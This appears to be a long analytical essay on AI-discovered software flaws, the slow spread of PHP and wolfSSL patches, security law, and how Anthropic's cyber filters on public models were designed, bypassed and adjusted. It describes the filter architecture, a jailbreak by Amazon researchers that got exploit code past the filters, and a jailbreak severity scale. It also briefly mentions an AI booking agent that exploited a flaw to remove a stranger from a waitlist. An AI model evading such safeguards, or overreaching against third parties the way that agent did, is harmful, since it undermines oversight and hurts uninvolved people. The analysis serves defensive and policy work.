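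Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found more encouraging evidence in *Milk or Wine* (2006), which asks whether software improves with age. They traced flaws through seven and a half years of OpenBSD and found strong statistical evidence that people reported flaws in the oldest code less often over time. The decline was slow, and half of the flaws that had been there from the start took at least 2.6 years to be found.

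The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found was in the code for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied, so the decline they measured was partly a decline in what people could find with the methods of the time. Reviewers and automated tools had also been over curl, which is about 30 years old, many times. Its maintainers still fixed more vulnerabilities in the first three months of 2026 than in either of the two previous years, according to KIOS's *How AI is getting better at finding security holes*.

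The RAND Corporation, a research institute, had unusual data on how often two parties find the same flaw. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart studied more than 200 exploits for flaws that were secret when the exploits' owners acquired them. The flaws survived for 6.9 years on average before becoming public. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of a stockpile. Such a low rate suggests that many flaws remain to be found, which favours Rescorla's side of the argument. But the searchers were people with their own habits and specialities, so the figure may not apply to AI.

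Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) argues that growing investment can help attackers at first and defenders later. A simplified version for software, with invented figures, goes as follows. A program has 100 flaws, each side finds any given flaw with the same probability, and the defender immediately fixes whatever it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses:

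usable flaws = 100 × chance the attacker finds it × chance the defender misses it

If an attacker and a defender each independently find 10% of 100 flaws, the attacker has 100 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 9, that the defender missed. At 50% the attacker has 25, at 90% it has 9 again, and at 99% it has about one. The risk is highest in the middle of this range, so better models can increase it before they reduce it.

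The calculation ends well for the defender only if the program's total number of flaws stays at 100. If better models also reveal new kinds of flaw, so that the total reaches 1,000 by the time each side finds 90%, the attacker has 90 usable flaws, more than at any earlier point. Stamos's two views therefore produce opposite forecasts from the same formula. The calculation also assumes that the defender repairs flaws instantly, which Glasswing's open-source projects did not do.

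### Estimating what is left

Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking the ones they catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This method, capture-recapture, works for flaws as well. Suppose that one search of a program finds 200 flaws, and that a separate search finds 150, of which 50 were in the first list. The second search caught 50 of the 200 known flaws, or 25%. If it caught 25% of all the flaws, its 150 must be a quarter of the total:

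estimated total = 200 × 150 ÷ 50 = 600

Together the searches found 200 + 150 − 50 = 300 different flaws, so another 300 remain. Such a figure would be much more useful than a patch count to anyone deciding whether software had become secure. To produce one, a company would need to run two searches over the same code and record the overlap before fixing anything.

The method assumes that finding a flaw in one search doesn't make the other search more likely to find it. Two similar AI models violate this assumption because they have learned from much the same code and security research, so they tend to notice the same flaws. If the overlap had been 100 instead of 50, the estimated total would have fallen to 300. The searches would have found 250 different flaws, so only 50 would seem to remain, even though the program was the same.

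Shared blind spots are a worse problem. If the program has 600 flaws that both models can recognise and 600 more that neither can, the original search results still give an estimated total of 600. That implies 300 flaws remain unfound, when the true number is 900, and further searching with those two models would never reveal the mistake.

There is some evidence of how much current models' findings overlap. Help Net Security reports that, in tests by a security firm Anthropic does not name, the other frontier models together found five in six of Mythos 5.2's confirmed bugs. A capture-recapture estimate would therefore be that they had caught about 83% of all the bugs in the code, but they could equally have missed many that Mythos also missed. Comparing a model with something unlike it, such as a human team or a fuzzer, would be a better test.

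Similarity between models makes the estimate unreliable, but it also helps defenders. An attacker whose model resembles the defender's will mostly find flaws that the defender has already fixed. If everyone searched with similar models, RAND's rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year would be much too low, and Rescorla's case against repair would be much weaker. The 900 unfound flaws become dangerous when someone gets a model that can find them.

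### Secure against the best searcher so far

Two years of expert review missed a weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers and a candidate for a US standard. Digital signatures let a recipient check who sent a message. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com.

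Cryptographers measure key strength in bits, and each lost bit halves the attacker's work. Cutting a key from 128 bits of strength to 64 therefore makes it about 18 billion billion times easier to break.

HAWK was as weak during its two years of review as it was on the day of the attack. The review showed only that the reviewers could not break it, just as a clean scan of a browser by today's best model shows only that the model found no flaws. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so its designers could withdraw it with little disruption. A company that had relaxed its safeguards because software passed such a scan would need to repeat the scan with each stronger model and be ready to tighten its safeguards again.

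### New code

Fixing flaws reduces their total number only if developers add new ones more slowly than they remove old ones. AI now writes a large share of new code. If a model makes half as many mistakes per line as a person but companies produce five times as much code, they add two and a half times as many flaws. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2022), Hammond Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub's Copilot 89 programming tasks that invite security flaws, and about 40% of the resulting programs were vulnerable. They tested a model from 2021, so the figure is a poor guide to what current models write. Companies can scan new code before they release it, when a flaw is easy to fix and users don't have to install a patch.

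A surer way to reduce the inflow of new flaws is to make some mistakes impossible. In older languages such as C and C++, a program can read or write outside its allotted memory, as FFmpeg's did. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent this, either by refusing to compile the faulty code or by stopping the program before it does harm. Google began writing most new Android code in such languages and left most of the old code alone. *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024), by Jeff Vander Stoep and Alex Rebert, reports that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024.

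They explain the fall partly by the age of the old code. They estimate that five-year-old code has between 3.4 and 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code, because people have already found many of them. Those ratios are based on vulnerabilities found by 2024. Mythos Preview's discoveries in Firefox and OpenBSD make the advice to leave old code alone look riskier, but the advice to write new code in a safer language still looks just as good.

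Rust programmers can switch off the protection in sections marked "unsafe", which they need for some low-level work. More importantly, many flaws have nothing to do with memory. The one Microsoft flaw under attack in November let a malicious message make Outlook connect to an attacker's server without the usual warning, exposing data the attacker could use to log in as the victim. October's flaw let attackers bypass the warning that Windows shows for files from the internet. Schneier on Security describes a mistake that a programmer could make in any language. A booking system for gym classes let anyone cancel other people's reservations, and an AI agent booking classes for its owner discovered this and removed a stranger from a waiting list.

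Formal verification goes further. Engineers write down precisely what a program should do and then prove, with a computer checking each step, that the code does it. *seL4* (2009), by Gerwin Klein and colleagues, describes such a proof for a small operating system core of about 8,700 lines of C. The proof took about 20 person-years, including the tools. AI should make such proofs take far less work. There is good evidence that the proofs are effective. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues report spending about six years of processor time trying to make CompCert, a verified compiler, produce wrong code. They found no such errors in its verified parts, but they found errors in every other compiler they tested.

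Within its scope, a proof rules out flaws that repeated searching could miss, leaving nothing for a stronger model to find. But that scope is narrower than it sounds. Klein and colleagues had to assume that the processor and compiler worked correctly, and someone must still decide what the program should do. A proof that a program implemented HAWK exactly as its designers specified would still be valid today, but it would not correct the weakness in HAWK's signatures.

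## PHP, wolfSSL and the delay between a fix and a protected user

A software fix can take a long time to reach the people who need it. In 2026, maintainers fixed a serious flaw in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, and another in wolfSSL, an encryption library inside billions of devices. Millions of servers still run the old version of PHP, and it is hard even to count the devices that contain the old version of wolfSSL.

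### How the PHP flaws came to light

PHP's developers had an early sign of trouble in 2024, according to @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026). While dealing with security audit results, one of them noticed that PHP could misbehave if it ran out of memory during a request. Nobody knew how an attacker could use this, and every proposed fix had a drawback, such as breaking existing websites or forcing the makers of add-ons to change their code. The developers could not agree on a fix and turned to clearer problems. The Korea Times' *What to know about the AI-detected security bug* (2026) reports that the PHP Foundation, which supports the language, has since called the delay a structural failure.

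The security company Calif began a new audit on July 30, 2026, at the Foundation's request. By August 11, one of its researchers had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to turn the old flaw into a way of taking over a server without a password. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) mentions the argument that the flaw was effectively harmless until AI made it exploitable. Daniel Card, a security consultant, gives AI less credit, telling ITPro that a person had decided where to look, building on a similar bug from 2004. Either way, the flaw became more dangerous in August without any change to the code. Anyone counting PHP's serious flaws a year earlier would have left it out because it had no known attack.

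The security company Wiz reported a second exploitable flaw on August 24. PHP released patches for both flaws on October 21, 71 days after Calif's report and within the usual 90 days.

PHP's maintainers had planned the release for October 22 and given Linux distributions and other suppliers the patches in advance so they could prepare their own versions. On October 20, someone posted the flaws' catalogue numbers on a public forum, and the maintainers moved the release up to October 21. Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit working. Then Chainguard, a supplier with early access, released patched software six hours before the official release, which gave attackers a chance to study the fix before most users could install it.

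Some attackers knew of the flaw even earlier. Amazon runs decoy servers to observe attacks, and one of them recorded an attempt to exploit it on October 17, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*. Amazon doesn't know how the attacker learned of the flaw.

### Why a patch can raise the danger

Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the ten hours before PHP's announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and hundreds of thousands within two hours. A patch shows attackers where the flaw was, so anyone who has not installed it suddenly faces many more attacks.

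A rough calculation with invented figures shows how much depends on installing the patch. Suppose five groups know of a secret flaw, and 1,000 can exploit it once the patch is public. If harm is proportional to the number of attackers multiplied by the share of unpatched systems, it falls below its starting level only when more than 99.5% of systems have the patch. Withholding the patch would still be worse if the secret is leaking anyway, as PHP's was. Maintainers can choose how long to let suppliers prepare, but each extra supplier they tell is another possible leak. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) describes a five-stage process that OpenAI has proposed for such cases. It gives early notice to organisations that protect many others, and maintainers make the final decision on which organisations to include. OpenAI has asked for advice on how to weigh wide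 notice against the risk of a leak.

Defenders have less and less time to respond. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, estimated in *How Low Can You Go?* (2024) that the average time between a patch and the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. According to UA.News' *OpenAI model helped identify a vulnerability in PHP*, former White House cybersecurity coordinator Michael Daniel says attackers now add a newly demonstrated flaw to their tools within hours or days, down from a month or two. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, added the PHP flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on October 26 and gave federal agencies until October 29 to act.

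Most organisations are far slower than that. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations fully fixed only about 54% of flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, such as firewalls, during the year, and the median time was 32 days. Mandiant and Verizon looked at different sets of flaws, so subtracting Mandiant's five days from Verizon's 32 gives only a rough idea of the exposure. Both figures predate the surge in flaws found by AI, which has given the same staff more patches to install.

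So far the PHP attacks have done less damage than the number of attempts suggests. About three weeks after the patch, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mostly through firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet. Entrevue's *PHP Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports another case, in which hackers linked to China combined the PHP flaws with one in Linux and took full control of 25 servers in four countries. From October 30, attackers also used the flaws against Check Point's security gateways, in some cases with destructive tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

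Researchers at Tenable attribute the low number of successful attacks to the work of adapting each intrusion to the target server's configuration. A capable model could do much of that work. If Tenable is right, safeguards against writing exploits are especially valuable in the weeks after a major patch, when the flaw is public and most systems still have it. Because each new patch begins another such period, a wave of patches can make the safeguards more useful for a while, even though it is supposed to make them unnecessary eventually.

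Attackers have historically exploited about 5% or 6% of known flaws, and Daniel sees no sign that the share is rising. But even if the share stays the same, attackers will exploit more flaws as the total grows. Researchers and vendors published more than 17,000 flaws a month in October and November, about four times the monthly average for 2025. At a 5% rate, attackers would exploit about 850 of each month's flaws.

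### Who installed the PHP patch

PHP is unusual because many web servers report which PHP version they run, so outsiders can watch the patch spread. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* tracked tens of thousands of live websites for two weeks.

| Websites | Showing a fixed version after two days | After two weeks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On five networks where the hosting company updates PHP | 95.6% | 96.4% |
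| On four cloud providers, where each owner updates PHP | 12.5% | 22.7% |
| All sites followed on supported versions | not given | 49% |
| Sites on older, unsupported versions | not given | 2.8% |

These figures are minimums because some suppliers install a fix without changing the version number, and the first three rows leave out sites that already showed a fixed version on October 22. IPinfo also chose hosting companies known to handle updates. Even so, fixes that leave the version number unchanged cannot explain most of the difference between 96% and 23%, because few of the cloud sites ran Linux distributions that patch this way.

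Neglect explains more of the delay. Two-thirds of the cloud sites were at least four releases behind when the patch came out, and fewer than one in five of those sites had the patch two weeks later. On a well-run hosting network, website owners didn't have to do anything to get it.

Caution also delays updates. Updates sometimes break things, and IPinfo reports that, according to the US Director of National Intelligence, patching kept some systems from restarting during an outage at the National Security Agency in November. PHP's *News Archive* (2026) warned that only an update was a complete solution. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to consider taking systems offline if they could not patch them immediately. Several did, and Australia's cyber agency took down the website that carried its advice.

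The largest group of exposed servers had no ordinary update to install. The scanning company Censys counted about 43 million PHP services that revealed their version. IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell* reports that, five days after the patch, about 24 million of these ran PHP 8.1 or older, which PHP no longer supports. Only 8.8 million vulnerable services could simply move to a finished release. PHP published source-code fixes for three older versions, but someone has to build the software from that code, and many owners of forgotten websites won't. Moving to a supported version instead may mean rewriting parts of the site.

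The pace also fell quickly. About 4.3 million services moved to a fixed version on each of October 22 and 23, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). By October 26, the daily figure was about 346,000. Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026) reports that on November 19, four weeks after the release, more than half of the servers that had been exposed were still unpatched. PHP fixed 18 more flaws that day, seven of them critical, so even owners who had updated in October had to update again, though the newer flaws affect only uncommon setups. PHP 8.2 will also lose support on December 31, and its remaining users will stop getting patches.

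### wolfSSL

When a device connects to a bank's website, the bank presents a certificate, a file that a trusted authority has signed to confirm who the bank is. The authority signs a digest, a short fingerprint of the certificate's contents. The digest has to be long enough that nobody can make a different certificate to match it. In some configurations, wolfSSL did not check the length and accepted signatures on digests that were too short to be safe. Anthropic reported in May that Mythos Preview had built an exploit that forged certificates, which would let an attacker run a fake bank website that looked genuine to the user.

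wolfSSL's developers responded quickly. The public record, MITRE's *wolfSSL ECDSA Certificate Verification* (2026), shows that they reserved a catalogue number for the flaw on March 30 and published the entry on April 9. They had released the corrected version, 5.9.1, on April 8. Solar Designer (2026), in *wolfSSL 5.9.1 CVE and non-CVE fixes*, reproduced the release notes, which list 21 vulnerabilities. They credit eight of these to Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini or to Calif working with Claude.

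Most people get wolfSSL inside products such as routers, so they have to wait for the maker's firmware update. BeyondMachines' *wolfSSL Patches Critical Certificate Forgery Vulnerability Affecting Billions of Devices* warns that older or unsupported devices may never get the fix and advises owners to isolate them from the internet. An encryption library doesn't normally reveal its version over the network, so a scan like the one IPinfo did for PHP would show little about which versions are in use.

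An owner may not know whether a product contains the flaw, because the product's name may not show which library it was built with. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5194* explains that the database program MariaDB comes with a copy of wolfSSL, but Red Hat builds its version with a different library, so its customers are not affected by the flaw.

According to GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, CISA had recorded no exploitation of the flaw by April 21. But that was less than two weeks after disclosure, and a successful forgery would be hard for its victim to notice.

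### Equipment that owners rarely update

wolfSSL is common in industrial controllers, which a factory or power plant often cannot restart without stopping work. Operators save updates for planned shutdowns that may be months apart. Medical devices last even longer than most industrial software. The FBI's *Unpatched and Outdated Medical Devices Provide Cyber Attack Opportunities* (2022) puts the working life of their hardware at 10 to 30 years, and makers may stop supporting the software long before that. PHP has the same problem. The forensics expert Hal Pomeranz, quoted in Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), expects many embedded installations never to receive the patch.

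Owners can protect such equipment without repairing it by disconnecting it from the internet. Attackers tampered with refrigeration systems in hundreds of French supermarkets on October 11 and 12. IPinfo had found 1,324 control panels of the same make in France reachable by anyone on the internet. A month later it found 131, because owners had responded to the attack by taking the rest offline. The number hardly changed when researchers published six new flaws in the newer controllers on November 11, so few more owners acted on that warning. Disconnecting the panels is only a partial remedy, since an intruder who gets into the supermarket's network by another route can still reach the controls.

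OpenAI has raised the more radical possibility of permanently scanning the whole internet and either alerting the owners of vulnerable systems or patching the systems directly. It also asks whether governments and operators should use a vulnerability to repair systems that they own or manage but can no longer log in to. That would reach some abandoned machines, but a faulty patch could stop a machine that nobody is watching, and on a hospital ward this could be as harmful as an attack.

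### Attacks that need no software flaw

In Verizon's 2025 report, attackers got in by using stolen or misused credentials in 22% of breaches and by exploiting vulnerabilities in 20%. The attack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments for much of the United States, began in February 2024 with stolen credentials. The company had not required a second proof of identity on a remote-access portal, and the attackers stole data on about 190 million people.

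Other attackers deceive people directly. In one case Anthropic described in May, an intruder took over a bank customer's email account and made fake phone calls to arrange a $1.5 million transfer. Mythos Preview helped the bank detect and stop the transfer. Such attacks do not depend on software flaws, so restrictions on phishing and malicious programs have to be judged by how well organisations check identities and detect intruders.

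### Security standards as law

Until recently, a company that shipped insecure software or abandoned it after a year usually broke no law. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) changes this for most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a network or another device. Makers will have to ship products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings. They must keep a list of the main components, which would help with the wolfSSL problem. They must also provide free security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Where appropriate, updates must install automatically unless the user opts out. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

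Most of these duties under the Act apply from December 11, 2027, but the reporting duty began on September 11, 2026. A maker that learns of attackers exploiting a vulnerability in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours, send a fuller notice within 72 hours, and report again within 14 days of having a fix. The reporting duty also covers products sold before the Act. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a set of amendments to EU digital law, the Digital Omnibus, which included a shared portal for incident reports but left both dates unchanged.

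The Act has large gaps. Medical devices, cars and aircraft fall under other EU laws. Free software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt, and non-profit bodies that support such software have lighter duties and face no fines. PHP's developers would therefore have few obligations, while a company that sells a firewall containing PHP is responsible for the whole product. If such a company finds a flaw in an open-source component, it must tell the maintainers and share any fix it writes. This could bring some paid labour to the volunteers whose overwork slowed Glasswing's repairs.

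The United States has mostly relied on persuasion and its power as a customer. CISA's voluntary Secure by Design pledge of 2024 asks software companies to make measurable progress on seven goals within a year, including fewer default passwords and more customers installing patches. It carries no penalties. Federal purchasing rules were stricter for a time. From 2022, the White House budget office required agencies to obtain a statement from suppliers that they followed secure development practices. In January 2025, President Biden ordered a tougher version, under which suppliers would also submit evidence for CISA to check. President Trump cancelled that part in June 2025, and in January 2026 the budget office withdrew the original requirement and let each agency decide what to ask for. Medical devices are an exception. Since 2023, makers of new connected devices have had to show the US regulator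 how they will find and patch vulnerabilities.

### Which standards could count as evidence

Products that meet the EU's rules will carry the CE mark, but makers will assess most products themselves. The rules require a product to have no known exploitable vulnerabilities, but like a clean scan by today's best model, meeting that requirement doesn't rule out attacks that nobody has found yet. In 2025, a firewall maker could have argued in good faith that PHP's memory problem was not exploitable, because nobody had found a practical attack.

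The duties to support products and install updates automatically would be better evidence, because they act directly on the delay. IPinfo's hosting companies show what happens when someone other than the owner is responsible for updates. But the main duties cover only products sold from December 2027, unless a maker substantially changes an older one. If a type of industrial controller lasts 15 years and owners replace the same number each year, two-thirds of those in use in December 2032 will still be ones sold before the duties applied.

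The reports of exploited flaws could eventually show whether attacks are becoming rarer. But they go to the authorities in confidence, and the EU's cybersecurity agency has until September 2028 to publish its first trend analysis.

The most direct evidence is the share of systems that have installed a patch, which the American pledge asks companies to increase. Even this share depends on which systems one counts. Five days after the PHP patch, almost 75% of the services on PHP 8.5, the newest version, were running the corrected release. Among all services that revealed their version, including the abandoned ones, the share was about 25%.

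## Claude Fable 5: a public release behind cyber filters

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, to the public on June 9, 2026, two months after it had withheld Mythos Preview. It did not wait for patches to reach users first, and relied on filters to keep attackers away from the model's most dangerous skills. Anthropic has changed those filters several times since, and its reasons for each change are good evidence of what makes a developer tighten or loosen cyber safeguards.

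### What the filters block

When the filters flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead, and the user sees a notice. At launch, Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards but still helps with requests they allow. The filters therefore block attackers only from the capabilities Fable 5 has beyond those of Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, describes a two-stage filter. A simple detector called a probe reads the model's internal activity on all traffic and flags anything related to cybersecurity. A separate AI model then examines the flagged conversations and uses the probe's result along with its own assessment to decide whether to block them. Anthropic trained this second stage mostly on long tasks in which a model works by itself, because it expects large-scale abuse to take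 that form.

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's filters aimed to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from antivirus programs | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't easily find | Block for the general public |
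| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign use | Fixing known flaws, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Prohibited requests help attackers far more than defenders. Security teams do use some of these techniques, such as evading detection, but Anthropic blocks them because they do so much harm in real attacks. High-risk requests, by contrast, are part of a security professional's ordinary work. A penetration tester may take exactly the same steps as an attacker, but with the system owner's permission. A classifier cannot confirm that permission from the conversation alone, so Anthropic blocks high-risk requests for the public and makes exceptions for users it has verified.

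The safety margin exists because classifiers make mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100, and a perfectly accurate one would score every dangerous request above 70. A real classifier sometimes gives a dangerous request only 55. If Anthropic blocks everything above 40, it catches that request, but it also blocks many harmless ones that score between 40 and 70. The margin also offers some protection against jailbreaks, because someone who gets slightly past the filters usually gets answers only to requests that were probably harmless anyway.

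### A line that moves with other models

Searching for flaws falls into two of the four categories. Anthropic treats it as high-risk if the flaws are "not easily found by other widely available models", and as low-risk if other models or tools can already find them. A flaw that only Fable 5 can find would give attackers something new, but when many models can find a flaw, Anthropic thinks it is better to let defenders use Fable 5 to find and fix it. The company makes no similar allowance for exploits that other models could write.

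The line between high-risk and low-risk requests therefore moves whenever other developers catch up. Suppose that in June only Fable 5 can find a certain kind of flaw in web servers, and by December three other public models can find it too. A request to look for that flaw would then go from high-risk to low-risk, even if nobody had repaired any servers.

Repairs can move the line in the opposite direction. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and any current model can find 80 of them, but only Fable 5 can find the other 20. At first, the rule lets Fable 5 help with four flaws out of five. Once the program's owner has fixed the 80 easy ones, the program is much safer, but the filters try to stop Fable 5 from finding any of the flaws that remain. Firefox may be moving this way, since Mozilla says each round of searching has left subtler bugs.

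The rule is also hard to apply because the classifier has to predict from the task how difficult a flaw will be to find. A request to check a file for mistakes looks the same whether the file contains an obvious flaw or one that only a top expert would notice, and often nobody knows which it is until the search is over.

### The June shutdown

Users complained about the filters immediately. SC Media reported that the filters blocked requests only loosely connected with security, even a request to read a blog post, and that security veteran Matt Suiche had triggered them by asking for secure code. Anthropic's scheme classes secure coding as benign, so those blocks were either mistakes or part of the safety margin. Mint's *Anthropic’s new fable AI model is met with user backlash over restrictions* describes similar anger among AI developers.

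Others thought the filters were too weak. Information Age's *Anthropic releases ‘Mythos-level’ chatbot to public* quotes Charles Guillemet of the security company Ledger, who expected attackers to get past them easily. The filters held in early tests by the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly, and Fable 5 handed every step of real exploitation work to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had also paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

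On June 12, three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, barring foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's filters. The model had identified several flaws for them and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Peter Swire, a former White House adviser interviewed in Stokel-Walker's *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (2026), thinks the government wanted a complete shutdown.

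Anthropic then tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done for Amazon. Many weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and China's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If these results are right, the researchers got nothing from Fable 5 that an attacker couldn't get from another model.

Anthropic made the filters stricter anyway, training a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. It acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic says that government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the old and new filters and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026)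 reports that US organisations running critical infrastructure got Mythos 5 back first. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic tightened the filters because someone had bypassed them and because the government could keep the product off the market, not because software had become less secure between June 9 and June 12. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Anthropic also promised to give government testers more early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards. After June, a developer that wants to loosen its filters has to consider whether officials will trust the result, no matter how many patches people have installed.

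### Scoring a jailbreak

During the shutdown, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale that it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It has five levels, from 0 (informational) through low, medium and high to 4 (critical), and each level is several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four scores:

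- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on. A jailbreak that works on only one flaw scores zero here.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

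Reviewers add up the scores and convert the total to a level, which they can then raise but not lower. If capability gain is zero, they stop scoring and assign the jailbreak level 0, however broad or easy to use it is.

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a free library that many Java programs use to keep records of their activity. A jailbreak that finds it would have been rated serious in December 2021 but would be rated zero today, because every scanner now detects it.

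The score drops to zero even if nobody has repaired Log4j. The US Cyber Safety Review Board predicted in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) that vulnerable copies would remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer. An attacker can still break into those systems with other tools. The score is a reasonable measure of how much harm the jailbreak adds, but it would be zero however many servers still had the flaw. Similarly, PHP's memory flaw became public knowledge in October while most of the affected servers still had it.

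A jailbreak ranks as less serious on the scale once the flaw it finds becomes public, because attackers already know about the flaw. If the jailbreak itself becomes public, its discoverability score rises to the maximum. The state of the world's software affects a jailbreak's level mainly when reviewers use their power to raise it, for instance because the jailbreak has revealed a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software. They cannot lower a level on the grounds that most users have installed the patch.

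If Anthropic's tests of other models are accurate, Amazon's finding would probably have scored at or near zero on the scale. Anthropic therefore has an interest in the scale's adoption, since wide agreement on it in June might have prevented the shutdown. The scale is still a sound measure of what an attacker gained from a particular jailbreak. But a jailbreak also provides information about the filter. Officials who learn that someone has reached a harmless part of a model's abilities may reasonably wonder whether the next person will reach a dangerous part, and comparing the first person's results with what other models can do doesn't answer that.

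### Searching source code

The first large relaxation came in July, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 with the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that anyone could use it to look for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic expected Opus 5's filters to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. Anthropic allowed the same use of Fable 5.1 on September 1. Both models' filters still blocked searches for flaws in compiled binaries, the machine-readable files that companies ship to customers.

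Anthropic's reason is that a company's own engineers usually have its source code, while an attacker often has only the binary. This reasoning works well for a bank checking its own applications, but less well for open-source software such as PHP or wolfSSL, whose source code anyone can download. The permission also does little for hospitals and other downstream users that have only the binary. A classifier can at least recognise the type of file, which is much easier than predicting how hard a flaw will be to find.

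The change also fits the rule about other widely available models. Anthropic tested three models, with their safeguards off, on finding new flaws in open-source programs and starting to build exploits for them. It also gave the models known flaws in an old version of Firefox and asked for complete exploits.

| Test | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trials that found a flaw in open-source programs | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
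| Open-source programs with the top exploit score | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Firefox trials that produced a working exploit | 52.4% | 88.4% | 98.0% |

Opus 5 was as good as the Mythos models at finding flaws but far behind at exploiting them. Since the public could already use Opus 5 to search source code for flaws, letting Fable 5.1 do the same gave attackers little extra help, as far as this test can show. Fable 5.1 was still blocked from writing exploits, where the gap was wide. But Opus 5, which set the new baseline, was also Anthropic's model. A developer that uses each model it opens up to justify opening up the next can loosen its safeguards step by step, whatever its rivals do.

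The system card concludes that Fable 5.1 gives no uplift on cyber tasks compared with Opus 4.8, because the filters triggered on every cyber test and Opus 4.8 handled the tests instead. But all of those tests involved building exploits or parts of them, so they provide little evidence about uplift for a user who only wants to find flaws in source code, which the filters now allow.

By November, the models no longer seemed equally good at finding flaws, because the other models in tests reported by Help Net Security had missed one in six of Mythos 5.2's confirmed bugs. Fable 5.2 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, so if its filters still allow searches of source code, as Fable 5.1's did, the public can now use it to find some flaws that no other model in those tests found. The rule Anthropic published in July would have treated such searches as high-risk.

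### Fewer blocks, same protection?

Anthropic also made the filters less likely to block harmless work. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1, which it presents as a response to developers' complaints. Joseph Perla, who runs a company that routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. The system card reports significantly fewer mistaken blocks with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5 at its launch, so Anthropic did more than reverse July's tightening.

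Anthropic still kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 than for Opus 5, because Fable 5.1 is better at cyber work. A more accurate classifier can make fewer mistaken blocks even with a wide margin, because fewer harmless requests look dangerous enough to fall within it. The margin's width depended on the model's strength and the classifier's quality, and Anthropic did not mention the state of the world's software.

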